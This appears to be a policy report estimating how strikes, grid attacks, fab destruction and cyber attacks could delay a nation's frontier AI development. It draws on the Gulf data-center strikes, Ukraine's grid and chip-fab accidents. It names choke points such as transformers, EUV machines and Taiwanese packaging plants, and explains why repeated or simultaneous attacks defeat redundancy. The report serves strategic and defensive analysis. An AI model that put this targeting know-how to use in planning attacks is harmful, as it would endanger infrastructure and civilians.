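Now suppose that a tenth of each zone's failures come from a shared cause that takes down every zone at once. Each zone still fails 1 percent of the time. But the shared cause alone now stops all three with probability 0.1 × 0.01, or one in a thousand, which is a thousand times as often as before. Adding zones barely helps:

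| Number of zones | Chance that all are down, if failures are independent | Chance that all are down, if a tenth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 900 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | about 1 in 1,000 |

Engineers call these common-cause failures. A flood or a faulty software update can produce one, but an attack is an extreme case because the attacker chooses the targets. If an attacker targets all three zones and has a 70 percent chance of disabling each, it disables at least two 78 percent of the time and all three 34 percent of the time, however reliable the zones have been in peacetime.

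Amazon's second UAE zone failed 18 hours after the first, and its second Bahrain zone failed at least three weeks after the first. Amazon lost its redundancy because the next strike came before it had repaired the damage from the last one. Spare sites protect an owner only if it can repair damage faster than it loses more sites, so an enemy that can keep attacking for weeks does not need to hit every site at once.

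Undamaged sites can also fail because they depend on sites that have been knocked out. In early March, machines already running in the third UAE zone mostly kept running, but customers could not start new ones anywhere in the region because some of the services that managed it relied on the damaged zones. Amazon partly worked around this with software changes. By March 3, customers could store new files in S3 and read them back, but full access to older files had to wait for physical repairs.

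Distance helps only if it puts a site beyond the attacker's reach. Amazon had separate regions in the UAE and Bahrain, but Iranian drones could reach both, so a customer with its main copy in one and its backup in the other could have lost both copies. Amazon recommended that customers move to the United States, Europe or the Asia-Pacific.

Similarly, if a frontier developer's campuses share a storage system, a login service or the software that assigns work to chips, losing one campus could idle chips at the others. The developer can find and remove such links in advance. After an attack, it would probably get some of the idle chips working again within days by changing software, as Amazon did with storage.

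### How far the Gulf case applies to frontier training

The Gulf sites ran banking, delivery, government and other services, and most of the harm came from interrupted service and lost data. A frontier developer can tolerate a pause in training more easily than a delivery company can tolerate an app outage. If the developer has copies of its weights and code elsewhere, its largest loss would be the chips, and Amazon's notices contain almost no information about those. The case is good evidence that a few drones can shut a large data center for months, but it is little help in estimating what fraction of the AI chips inside would survive.

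Amazon also had little need to hurry. It could move customers to its data centers on other continents, and it planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure. The two regions brought in about 1 percent of its cloud revenue. The five largest American AI campuses each have, on average, about 4 percent of the country's AI compute. A developer that lost one of these campuses could move its work only by taking chips from paying customers or other research, so it would have a much stronger reason to hurry.

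The war slowed the repairs. Amazon had to coordinate with local authorities and keep its staff safe, and Iran hit the sites several times. When Amazon forecast months of repairs, the United States and Iran were already observing what Tom's Hardware called an uneasy truce. A company has little reason to rush new servers into a building that may be hit again. So the time Amazon spent on recovery, at least six months, is not a measure of how long the engineering alone required.

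A government that treated its AI effort as a wartime priority could shorten the repair by insuring the owner, waiving permits, sending in military engineers and putting the site first in line for equipment. These measures would not prevent another strike, so the government would still have to decide whether to rebuild in the same place or put the new chips somewhere harder to reach.

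## How dependent AI clusters are on exposed power supplies

An attacker can stop a data center by cutting its power, without hitting the data center itself. The power stations, lines and substations that supply it are mostly outside its fence, and much of the equipment stands in the open. But a power cut leaves the chips intact, so the delay depends on how long the owner goes without electricity.

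### From power station to chip

At a power station, a step-up transformer raises the voltage of the generators' output because transmission lines lose less energy at high voltage. The lines carry the electricity to substations, where other transformers lower the voltage. A large AI campus usually has its own substation. Smaller transformers beside each building lower the voltage further, and equipment in the server racks converts the supply to direct current at about one volt for the chips.

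The largest AI campuses need more power than many cities. San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon's New Carlisle campus had 1,037 megawatts of IT power. Epoch adds a standard 20 percent for cooling and other overheads at the biggest cloud companies, which would bring the campus's peak demand to about 1,240 megawatts. In December, Epoch estimated that Colossus 2 had 1,246 megawatts of IT power. Epoch adds 40 percent for overheads at sites with other owners, which would bring peak demand there to about 1,740 megawatts.

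These loads are huge for one site but small for a large country. In *What you need to know about AI data centers*, Epoch AI projects that American AI data centers will need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5 percent of American power generation and would be 2.5 percent of China's.

### Batteries, diesel and gas turbines

When the grid fails, batteries typically power a data center for a few minutes, long enough for diesel generators to start or for the computers to save their work and shut down. Operators commonly store enough diesel for a day or two. Some developers buy less backup power for training than for customer services, since a training run can pause.

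Running a campus on diesel for weeks would be a serious logistical problem. Generators burn roughly a quarter of a liter per kilowatt-hour, so a one-gigawatt campus would need about six million liters a day, or some 200 tanker truckloads, and about 150,000 tonnes a month. For comparison, all of Ukraine imported nearly a million tonnes of petrol and diesel a month in December 2025 and January 2026, when blackouts had raised demand for generator fuel, according to *Racing against the next winter* (2026) by OSW, a Warsaw research institute.

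Some developers install gas turbines on site, partly because a grid connection can take years. A campus that can run on its own turbines depends on a gas pipeline instead of distant power stations and transmission lines. Gas is much harder than diesel to store on site in large quantities, although some turbines can burn either.

Russian strikes disrupted Ukraine's gas supply badly but briefly. In October 2025 they shut down almost 60 percent of the country's gas production, the International Energy Agency (IEA) reported in *Ukraine's Energy Security* (2025). But a consultancy cited by OSW estimated that output for the whole year fell only about 7 percent.

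The IEA also points out that small gas plants are more complicated and costly to attack than large central ones. Small plants have that advantage because they are spread out. A gigawatt of turbines on one campus amounts to a large central plant, and an attacker who can reach the data halls can reach the turbines too.

### How long replacements take

The average wait for a transformer rose from about 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 weeks in 2024, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*. By the second quarter of 2025, the average was 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for the step-up units at power stations, according to a Wood Mackenzie survey reported by Power Magazine. In May 2026, pv magazine reported waits of up to four years for high-capacity units.

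Gas turbines take even longer to obtain. Siemens Energy has sold out its production and is filling orders for 2030 and 2031, according to Argus' *Data centers drive US gas turbine backlog* (2026). A Mitsubishi Power executive put industry-wide delivery times at five years in S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026). GE Vernova has a backlog of 116 gigawatts, according to Jaffe's *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (2026).

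Most of that wait is time spent in the queue. GE Vernova expected to be producing 20 gigawatts a year by the third quarter of 2026, according to Turbomachinery Magazine (2026). At that rate, the backlog would take nearly six years to clear, but a campus the size of New Carlisle would need only about three weeks' production. Installation would add months, but a customer at the front of the queue would still wait far less than five years.

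A government can put a buyer ahead of others waiting for grid equipment. Under the Defense Production Act, the American president can require companies to fill defense orders first and can help pay for new factories, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Trump’s DPA Play* explains. In April 2026 President Trump declared transformers and other grid equipment essential to national defense. The *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act* (Federal Register, 2026) also found that American industry could not supply them in time without government help. It was unclear at the time where the money for that help would come from.

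Priority orders help less when the factories are abroad. The United States has only two plants that can make the large transformers its most important data centers need, and China produces over 70 percent of the world's transformer steel, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk*. After an attack, Washington would have to persuade allies to give up their places in the queue for transformers. China could instruct its manufacturers to fill domestic orders first, so it would probably replace lost transformers faster.

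The quickest way to get replacement equipment is to take it from another user. Data center developers account for most of the demand for Siemens Energy's turbines, so a government could redirect machines meant for new campuses to damaged ones. Transformers are harder to swap because their voltages and other specifications have to match. According to the IEA's *Energy System Resilience*, Austria's grid operator has cut its range to four standard transformer designs so that one spare can serve several substations. The Foreign Policy Research Institute wants the United States to build a strategic reserve of grid parts and give key data centers priority for transformers and power.

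### Ukraine's grid under attack

Russia's campaign against Ukraine's grid is the best evidence of how a power system holds up under years of attack. The IEA's two reports give these figures for the generating capacity available to Ukraine:

| Date | Available capacity |
|---|---|
| Before the 2022 invasion | 38 GW |
| After the first year of war | 19 GW |
| After attacks in spring 2024 | 12 GW |
| Before winter 2024–25 | 15 GW |
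| October 2025 (official forecast) | 17.6 GW |
| January 2026 | about 11 GW |

The first drop includes plants that Russian forces occupied, which Ukraine could not repair. Later losses came mostly from strikes. Over the winter of 2025–26, Russia damaged or destroyed about 9 gigawatts, more than half of what had been available. Crews had partially restored 3.5 gigawatts by early March (Ministry of Energy of Ukraine, 2026) and more than 4 gigawatts a month later, according to *Ukrainian energy workers restore more than 4 GW of generation* (Kyrychenko, 2026). They therefore restored about two-thirds of a gigawatt a month while the attacks continued.

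Crews usually repaired drone damage within several to a dozen hours, according to OSW, which concluded that Russia had weakened the system but again failed to paralyze it. Power stations took far longer to repair. In Ukrinform's *Expert on Ukraine’s power system after Russian strikes*, an energy specialist said that repairs from the 2022–2023 attacks were still going on and that boilers and turbines take a long time to manufacture.

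Repeated attacks undid much of the recovery. Russia destroyed the Trypilska power plant in spring 2024, Ukraine rebuilt it, and 19 drones severely damaged it again in September 2025. A Ukrainian minister said in January 2026 that Russia had again destroyed much of the restored capacity and that the cycle "keeps repeating" (UNITED24 Media, 2026). An attacker can also choose when to strike. OSW warned in April that Russia might wait until autumn to hit repaired plants, too late for Ukraine to fix them before winter.

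Russia stepped up its attacks that autumn. From the start of September to October 30, it damaged more than 800 pieces of energy equipment (Shakhova 2026, *Russia has damaged more than 800 Ukrainian energy assets since September*). Ukraine lost about 350 of them completely, according to ForUA's *Російські атаки пошкодили понад 800 одиниць обладнання на енергооб’єктах* (2026). On November 3, the year's largest attack on the energy system halted three power plants, according to Culverwell's *Russia hits substation critical for nuclear power plant in biggest mass attack* (2026). By early December, the grid operator had extended round-the-clock outages to most regions, and the energy minister accused Russia of targeting repair crews (Vivdych 2026, *Fix it, get hit again*).

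Foreign help mattered a great deal to Ukraine, though large spare transformers were scarce. Lithuania gave it two big transformers that crews could install immediately, because both countries had inherited the same Soviet voltages. Many other donated transformers needed extra engineering work before crews could install them. Ukraine's energy ministry reported 114 shipments from partners, which weighed 1,713 tonnes, or about 15 tonnes each. A large transformer can weigh 200 tonnes, so most of this aid must have been smaller equipment. Imported electricity also covered about 20 percent of Ukraine's consumption during the winter. The United States and China could not import nearly that share from their neighbors.

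Russia's campaign against Ukraine's energy system used 1,800 missiles and 50,000 drones in 2025 alone, according to Ukrainian figures that the IEA cites. The American power system is about 16 times as large as Ukraine's was before the war, and China's is about 32 times as large, based on Epoch's percentages. Neither the United States nor China could launch attacks on that scale across the Pacific as easily as Russia can across a land border.

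### How much delay a power cut would cause

A state that loses much of its electricity can choose which users to cut off. In January 2026 Ukraine could supply about 61 percent of demand, and it used scheduled household cuts to save power for essential facilities. If the United States could meet only that share of its demand, AI data centers that normally used 5 percent of its power would need about 8 percent of what remained. The government could keep all of them running if the surviving power could reach them. In Ukraine, power sometimes could not reach the places that needed it, because attacks increasingly cut off well-supplied western regions from eastern regions that were short of power.

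An attacker might instead try to cut power to the campuses. That would take far fewer weapons than a national campaign and harm civilians less, but the defender could concentrate its crews, spare transformers and mobile generators on the same few places. Small generators would not meet the campuses' needs, though. By March 2026 Ukraine had commissioned about 900 megawatts of new distributed generation, less than New Carlisle needs at its peak. The attacker would also have to cut power to many sites at once, since the five largest campuses have only about a fifth of American AI compute and developers can move work to any campus that still has power.

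Even a complete blackout would delay a fast-growing effort by less than the blackout's own length. As a simplified example, suppose that a state's compute grows 3.3-fold a year, as the world's has, and that it reaches a given level of AI once its chips have done a certain total amount of calculation. Suppose also that a blackout stops every cluster for three months, while new chips keep arriving and start work when the power returns. The lost calculation equals about 35 percent of everything done before the blackout. If the state would otherwise have reached the level T years after the blackout began, the delay is ln(1 + 0.35/3.3ᵀ)/ln 3.3 years. A level due on the day the power returns is delayed by about 10 weeks, one due a year after the blackout began by about a month, and one due after two years by about 10 days.

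The delay would be much longer if the defender had to wait two years or more for transformers, because new chips would have no power either. If only some campuses lost power, their owners would probably move the servers well before then, because chips are portable and those left idle for two years would make up less than a tenth of the total stock by the time they were switched back on, if the stock kept growing at the same rate.

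### Harm to civilians and the risk of escalation

Giving AI priority for scarce power leaves less for everyone else. Several times during the winter of 2025–26, multi-day outages in Kyiv left about 6,000 apartment buildings without heat, affecting an estimated two million people. Some homes cooled to 12°C, and hospitals had to rely on generators and solar panels. A campaign against a rival's national grid could therefore greatly harm civilians while barely slowing its AI effort.

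The laws of war allow attacks on a power facility only if it contributes effectively to military action, destroying it offers a definite military advantage, and the expected harm to civilians is not excessive in relation to that advantage. An attacker would have to argue that slowing a rival's AI development met these conditions, which would be difficult if many of the chips were serving ordinary businesses. In 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for four senior Russian officials and commanders over strikes on Ukraine's electricity system. The United States and China are not members of the court, so they would probably worry more about political damage than about a trial.

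Strikes on a grid can also look like the start of a wider war, because military bases and communications use the same electricity as homes. The November 3 attack included drones aimed at a substation that a Ukrainian nuclear plant needed for stable operation, and Ukraine's energy minister called it a threat to the nuclear safety of all Europe. An attacker might avoid physical damage by breaking into the grid's control systems, but hospitals and homes could still lose power. A nuclear-armed government whose cities lost power would have little time to work out whether the attacker was targeting its AI effort or its ability to fight back.

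## How fragile chip plants are and how long they take to rebuild

A state that loses a data center or its power supply can recover by buying more chips, as long as somebody is still making them. Losing the chip plants would rule that out. Chip plants are delicate, and a tremor or a half-hour power cut can ruin months of work. Yet in the major accidents since 1999, plants whose machines survived were working again within hours to a few months. Replacing a destroyed plant would take roughly two to six years.

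### From silicon wafer to AI chip

A fab starts with a polished disc of silicon, usually 30 centimeters across. Machines add a thin layer of material, print a pattern on it with light, etch away the parts the pattern leaves exposed, and repeat this for the next layer. The process involves hundreds of steps. An advanced chip can take months to get through a fab, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC resumes chip production following biggest earthquake in 25 years*.

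The printing step is called lithography. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which a lithography machine makes by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines. Each weighs more than 150 tonnes, and the German optics firm Zeiss is the sole supplier of its mirrors.

Memory makers use similar plants to produce high-bandwidth memory, which advanced packaging then joins to the processor. A few companies dominate each of these steps:

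| Step | Leading producers | Main locations | China's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands | No known volume production |
| AI processors | TSMC | Taiwan, with some output in Arizona | SMIC, with older machines and much lower output |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Mostly South Korea | CXMT, well behind the leaders |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Mostly Taiwan | Several smaller domestic firms |

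TSMC makes the AI processors that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design. TrendForce's *7.0 Quake Hits* (2025) reports that TSMC's most advanced lines are mainly in southern Taiwan. Hsinchu, in the north, also makes 2-nanometer chips, the newest generation. Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* (2026), a post on an industry blog, puts TSMC's 2-nanometer capacity at around 90,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 but notes estimates as high as 140,000. Intel's most advanced line can probably make at most about 40,000 a month.

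Arizona is TSMC's main alternative to Taiwan for leading chips. The company's first fab there has made 4-nanometer chips in volume since late 2024, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). TSMC plans to spend $265 billion on the site, which it says will eventually produce tens of thousands of wafers a month. Packaging lags because TSMC began early construction of its first Arizona packaging plant only in 2026.

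SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, produces AI processors for Huawei. Export controls prevent it from buying EUV machines, so it prints fine layers with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines in several passes, which takes longer and spoils more chips. Public figures for SMIC's advanced output are unreliable, but the Carnegie estimate that China made 1 to 4 percent as many AI chips as the United States in 2025 gives an idea of the scale. TSMC made most of the American chips in Taiwan.

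Memory makers compete with processor makers for the same lithography machines. In MarketBeat's *ASML Q4 2025 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript*, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said memory makers were using EUV for more layers and expected memory to stay in very tight supply through at least 2026. A country that lost memory plants would therefore join the same queue for machines as one that lost processor fabs.

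### Why a short interruption can cost months of output

The smallest features on an advanced chip are thousands of times narrower than a human hair, so a speck of dust can ruin a chip and a slight vibration can blur its pattern. Chip plants filter their air continuously and keep their clean rooms at a nearly constant temperature. They also need steady supplies of very pure water and various gases, some toxic or flammable.

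NXP, a Dutch chipmaker, described how a winter storm cut off power, gas and water to its two fabs in Austin, Texas, in February 2021. Losing any of them, "even for a fraction of a second", makes a fab's systems pause, and staff must then recheck its equipment and wafers. NXP normally takes about a week to shut down a fab safely and two more weeks to restart it, but the storm left it only hours for the shutdown. Staff had to restore the safety systems before they could test just under 1,000 machines in each fab, and that work was still going on in mid-March. The cold had also burst pipes in air-handling units that NXP had expected to last as long as the building, so crews cut holes in the roof and lifted the replacements in by crane.

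Even short power cuts can be expensive. SamMobile's *Samsung temporarily shuts down its chip plant in Texas* (2021) reports that a 30-minute cut at a Samsung fab in 2018 destroyed 3 percent of the world's supply of NAND flash memory. That figure presumably refers to one month's supply. TSMC acknowledges in its 2024 annual report that dips and surges on the grid have occasionally interrupted its production too.

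Accidents at a fab are costly because it always holds months of unfinished work. Suppose wafers spend three months in a fab and an accident ruins them all. Even if every machine restarts the next day, the fab will ship nothing for three months. If the wafers survive, it can start shipping again almost at once. A company can therefore declare its machines "recovered" long before customers get their chips.

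Accidents usually ruin some of a chip plant's wafers. According to the research firm TrendForce, the memory maker Micron had almost fully recovered from the Taiwan earthquake of April 3, 2024 by April 8. But one Micron plant had reportedly scrapped over 60 percent of its wafers in progress, according to PC Gamer's *Taiwanese chipmaking bounces back after last week's 7.4 magnitude earthquake*.

### How fabs have recovered from accidents

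The table below compares the best-documented accidents. The entries for both Renesas accidents, TSMC's broken masks in 1999 and TSMC's recovery in January 2025 come from company notices. The wafer count for January 2025 comes from Tom's Hardware's *Earthquake may have affected 20,000 TSMC wafers*, and TSMC's output figures for 1999 come from Semiconductor Digest. The April 2024 entries come from TrendForce's *TSMC to Recognize NTD 3 Billion Earthquake Loss* (2024), and the December 2025 entries from TrendForce's report on that earthquake. The Samsung entries come from DCD, a trade publication.

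| Plant | Cause | Main damage | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Taiwan, September 1999 | Earthquake, then a power shortage | Broken masks (the templates for chip patterns) | 20% of output on day 5, 90% on day 8 |
| Renesas, Naka, Japan, March 2011 | Earthquake | Part of the equipment | Mass production after 12 weeks; normal shipments expected after more than 6 months |
| Samsung, Austin, February 2021 | Loss of power and water | 71,000 wafers affected | More than a month to full capacity |
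| Renesas, Naka, March 2021 | Fire | 23 machines and the clean room | Restart after 29 days, full capacity after 97 |
| TSMC, Taiwan, April 2024 | Earthquake | Scrapped wafers | Over 70% of equipment within 10 hours, all within 3 days |
| TSMC, Taiwan, January 2025 | Earthquake | Up to 20,000 wafers affected | Normal operation by the company's report 20 days later |
| TSMC, Taiwan, December 2025 | Earthquake | Some wafers and quartz parts | Nearly full production expected within 2 days |

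TSMC's buildings and main systems withstood the 1999 earthquake, but on day 3 the company was getting only a quarter of its usual electricity, and full power didn't return until day 5. In the 2024 earthquake the power stayed on, which probably explains much of the faster recovery. Preparation also helped. Few contract chipmakers had bolted their machines to the floor in 1999, while TSMC now anchors its equipment and installs seismic isolation systems.

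UMC, another Taiwanese chipmaker, had 90 percent of its machinery back in production within six days of the 1999 earthquake, but its sales took longer to recover. UMC's *Return to Production for 90% of Fab Equipment* (1999) forecast a 25 percent fall in that month's revenue. A day later, UMC (1999) added that its main companies would also lose 12.5 percent of their October revenue.

An earthquake's magnitude is a poor guide to its cost. The magnitude 6.4 earthquake in January 2025 cost TSMC NT$5.3 billion after insurance, compared with NT$3 billion for the magnitude 7.2 earthquake in April 2024. The 2025 earthquake probably cost more because it struck southern Taiwan, close to the company's newest lines. Even so, the loss of about $160 million was less than 1 percent of the quarterly revenue that TSMC (2025) forecast.

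The 2021 fire at Renesas, a Japanese maker of car chips, is closer to what a small attack might do. It started in one machine and burned 600 square meters, about 5 percent of the clean room on the affected line. It destroyed 11 machines, or 2 percent of the total, according to Renesas' *UPDATE 2* (2021). A later count found 23 affected machines. Yet the entire line stopped. All its machines shared the same clean room and utilities, and the fire had damaged the water and air systems.

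Renesas quickly got help from its partners, equipment makers and construction companies, which sent as many as 1,600 people a day, according to its *UPDATE 5* (2021). It also found replacements for 17 of the 23 machines within about six weeks of the fire. But Renesas' *UPDATE 6* (2021) records that capacity was below 10 percent of normal when production restarted. The company hoped to restore full capacity by the end of May but reached only 88 percent, according to its *UPDATE 9* (2021). Full capacity returned on June 24, and Renesas expected shipments to follow about four weeks later, according to its *UPDATE 10* (2021).

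After the 2011 earthquake in Japan, more than 2,000 outside workers helped Renesas move its planned restart from July to June (Renesas 2011). Within days of the 1999 earthquake in Taiwan, TSMC (1999) reported that equipment makers had sent experienced crews from abroad. A fab damaged in a war might not get such help, because foreign engineers would be reluctant to work in a building that an enemy could hit again, and several fabs might need the same specialists at once.

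The damage also depends on warning time. Samsung's Austin plant had time to prepare for the loss of power and water, one of its executives said in ChannelNews' *Texas Power and Water Outages Cost Samsung Over $347 Million*. It still lost 300 to 400 billion won. A surprise attack that cut off the same utilities would probably ruin more wafers and could damage more machines.

### Shortages of helium and other materials

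A fab with all its machines intact can still stop for lack of materials. Fabs use helium to carry heat away from wafers, and Qatar produced about 30 percent of the world's supply until Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz during the war in the Persian Gulf. Iranian strikes also damaged Qatar's infrastructure.

Taiwan was more exposed than any other major buyer. It got nearly 88 percent of its rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 percent four years earlier (Hsiao 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). Russia then imposed temporary controls on helium exports in April, and China introduced a temporary ban on July 10 (Hsiao 2026, *China's temporary helium export ban*).

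Chipmakers have coped so far. *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026) used customs data to show that by July each of the three was getting more of its helium and similar gases from the United States than from any other country. A chemist interviewed in November for Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) had not heard of any company closing a plant. SK Hynix said earlier in the year that its stocks and range of suppliers left "almost no chance" of disruption. However, a smaller American chipmaker reported that one of its three suppliers was rationing deliveries.

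Helium would be very difficult to replace if supplies ran out. A physicist told Marketplace that neon could replace it but might cost 10,000 times as much. The American government sold its helium reserve in 2024, two years before the shortage. In October 2026 it added helium to its list of critical materials, which makes more federal financing available to producers (St. John, 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*).

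Helium is easier to replace than some other inputs because several countries produce it, and chipmakers can outbid many other users. An attacker might do more harm by cutting off a specialized chemical that only one or two factories make. But buyers would have stocks, and the supplier could start rebuilding immediately. The helium shortage suggests that losing a large share of one material does not necessarily stop production, even after eight months.

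### Replacing a destroyed fab

TSMC's Arizona project provides the best public record of how long a leading fab takes to build. TSMC broke ground on the first fab in 2021 and had it in volume production in late 2024, about three and a half years later. In December 2022, the company said that it had started building a second fab and that production there would begin in 2026 (TSMC 2022). NIST, an American government agency, later published a schedule that moved the date to 2028. TSMC now expects volume production at the second fab in the second half of 2027, nearly five years after work began.

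Some of that time reflects business decisions. TSMC finished the structure of the second fab in 2025 but scheduled the first machines for the last quarter of 2026, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026). Fitting out a clean room takes months, but a company in an emergency would probably have moved faster. TSMC broke ground on the third fab in April 2025 (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick Visits TSMC Arizona Fabrication Facility*) and plans to move machines in 29 months later.

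TSMC builds faster in Taiwan, where it has experienced contractors and nearby suppliers. In October 2026 it announced another 3-nanometer fab in Tainan, with production due in the first half of 2028, according to Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026). That would be 15 to 20 months after the announcement. The schedule is still only a plan, and it depends on a working industry around the site, which might not survive an attack on Taiwan.

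Replacing the machines may take longer than putting up a new building. ASML (2026) reports that it sold 300 new and 27 used lithography systems in 2025, down from 380 new and 38 used in 2024. Only around 50 a year have been EUV machines. Most of the orders ASML took in late 2025 were for delivery in 2027, according to Futurum Group's *ASML Q4 FY 2025 Earnings*. Shilov (2026) reported in *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* that by October 2026 customers were eager to reserve machines for 2030.

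ASML had planned to raise its capacity by 30 percent in 2027 and possibly by another 30 percent in 2028 (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*). The company now says this will not fully meet demand and is looking for ways to expand further (Evertiq, 2026, *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028*).

A fab also needs people who know how to run it. TSMC expects its first three Arizona fabs to employ 6,000 people directly, or about 2,000 each, and more than 10,000 construction workers helped build the site. In 2023 it postponed production at the first fab, blaming a shortage of workers who could install the equipment, and brought in technicians from Taiwan. The production line's yield, or share of usable chips, later reached about 92 percent, a few points above comparable output in Hsinchu, according to Borecraft's *TSMC’s Arizona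 fab is finally profitable after $1.25B in losses* (2026). TSMC had copied a manufacturing process to another continent with help from its staff in Taiwan. If an attack killed or scattered those engineers, written instructions for the process would be much less useful.

Some rebuilding steps can overlap, so adding their durations would overstate the total time. The table gives a rough range for one leading fab. The estimates for clearing the site and producing the first chips are judgments, while the others follow from TSMC's schedules and ASML's order queue.

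| Step | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Clear or choose a site, design the plant, get permits | 1 month | 6 months |
| Build the plant and fit out the clean room | 12 months | 29 months |
| Wait for machines, counted from the start | 12 months | 48 months |
| Install and tune the machines, run trial production | 6 months | 15 months |
| Process, package and approve the first volume chips | 4 months | 6 months |
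| **Total, allowing for overlap** | **about 2 years** | **nearly 6 years** |

In the fast case, construction limits the speed of rebuilding because the machines arrive before the building is ready, while in the slow case the building is finished before the machines arrive. The slow case assumes that the owner joins the back of the queue for machines and cannot start tuning the production line until the last ones arrive, so it is pessimistic for a government that treats rebuilding as urgent.

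Emergency money would help most with construction and the wait for machines. A government could waive permits, pay for construction around the clock and compensate other chipmakers for giving up their machines. It could also move working machines from less important fabs, although taking apart, shipping and recalibrating a lithography machine would take months. The American government could not simply order ASML to fill its orders first and would have to persuade the company and the Dutch government.

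Extra money would speed up the later steps much less. Engineers have to run wafers through the line, find out why some chips fail, adjust the machines and try again. Each complete trial takes as long as a wafer takes to pass through the fab. Paying ASML more would not quickly increase the supply of EUV mirrors either, because Zeiss, which makes them, would first have to expand its specialized production.

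Losing many fabs at once would be much worse than losing one. As a simplified example, suppose an attack destroys fabs with 200 EUV machines, and ASML, which has been making 50 a year, raises its output by 30 percent in each of the next two years. Replacing all 200 takes about 2.6 years if every new machine goes to the rebuilding, and about five if half go to other customers. The builders would then need several more months to bring the last lines into production.

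### Who would lose most from an attack on Taiwan

Losing TSMC's plants in Taiwan would hurt the American AI effort most, because they make most of its new processors and package nearly all of them. Samsung and Intel also make advanced chips, but a chip designed for one company's manufacturing process needs extensive changes before another company can make it. Redesigning and testing a large processor would probably take a year or more. The length of the delay to American AI would depend on how many chips it had already installed.

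Chip plants in Arizona could make up for some of the lost production. A processor the size of Nvidia's H100 covers about 8 square centimeters, so a wafer holds around 60. If 40 of those work, a fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month can make 9.6 million processors a year. That is more than half the world's current stock of 17.1 million H100-equivalents. The first Arizona fab already makes 4-nanometer chips for Nvidia, so the United States would have a suitable building and manufacturing process.

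But the fab also makes chips for other customers. Apple alone expects more than 100 million chips from it in 2026, though most phone and watch chips are far smaller than AI processors. The American government could give AI chips priority, but it would still need packaging and high-bandwidth memory. Until the Arizona packaging plants open, losing Taiwan's packaging plants could leave American companies with finished processor wafers that they could not turn into usable AI chips.

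China would lose chips too. TSMC probably made most of the smuggled chips that supply perhaps a third of Chinese compute, and Chinese developers would have fewer new chips to rent abroad. If SMIC's plants were not damaged in the war, they would keep producing chips, so China would lose a smaller share of its supply than the United States would.

China might still not end up with more new chips than the United States. Its 2025 production was only 1 to 4 percent of the American total, so the United States would have had to lose 96 to 99 percent of its supply that year to fall to the same level. China's output has probably grown since, but a few surviving plants in Arizona might keep American production ahead if their chips could be packaged.

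If an attack destroyed SMIC's advanced plants instead, American supply would continue and China would have to rebuild without foreign help, though it has a large stock of machines to draw on. Chinese customers bought 41 percent of the systems ASML sold in 2024 and 33 percent in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. That comes to roughly 250 to 280 machines over the two years. None were EUV machines, and many were probably too old a type for advanced chips, but China could move suitable ones from plants that make simpler products.

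China could then rebuild a modest amount of advanced production without waiting for ASML. How much would depend on how many suitable DUV machines survived, and on whether it had the spare parts and skilled technicians to keep them running. Each further attack would destroy machines that China could not buy again from abroad and could not replace at least until its own manufacturers could supply them.

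## What cyber attacks could and could not achieve

A state that could not hit a rival's data centers with missiles might still reach them through a network, or through an employee or supplier with access. A cyber attack can interrupt service, damage equipment through the computers that control it, erase stored data or corrupt a model. Operators usually notice the first three quickly and can reverse most of the harm. Corruption is harder to detect, so it could delay the rival longer.

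### Interruption, damage and erased data

An attack that only interrupts work makes machines unavailable but leaves them and their files intact. Operators notice because the work stops. They shut the intruder out, restart the affected systems from clean software and resume training from the last saved version of the model. To do lasting harm, the attacker would have to keep the cluster down for months or take it down repeatedly.

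Russian hackers disrupted Ukraine's power grid in 2015 and 2016, as a security company executive recalls in CyberScoop's *Why data centers now belong on the critical infrastructure list*. The first attack cut off about 225,000 customers, but the grid companies restored power within hours, partly by sending staff to work switches by hand. Missiles and drones have since kept power stations on the same grid out of action for months.

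Damaging equipment is harder. Data centers use industrial controls for cooling, fire suppression and building access. In Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026), a former White House cyber official warns that an attacker who compromised these systems could essentially shut down all the computers. But a shutdown would only interrupt work. Lasting harm would require breaking parts that take months to replace, probably at many sites. Chips switch themselves off when they overheat, and some other protective devices work without software. Staff would notice alarms or the broken equipment, though they might at first think it was an accident. They could run some systems by hand while waiting for replacement parts. Stuxnet, a worm that broke centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant around 2009, proved that code can destroy machines,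 but its makers had to design it for that plant.

Erasing data can stop an organization quickly. In March 2026, attackers wiped thousands of computers at Stryker, an American maker of medical devices, and reportedly halted its production worldwide, according to CyberScoop. A group sympathetic to Iran claimed responsibility. A frontier developer hit by such an attack would notice at once and would have to reinstall its systems and restore its files from backups, but its chips would still work. The loss would last only if the attacker erased every copy of something the developer could not recreate, and a network intruder cannot reach a copy kept offline.

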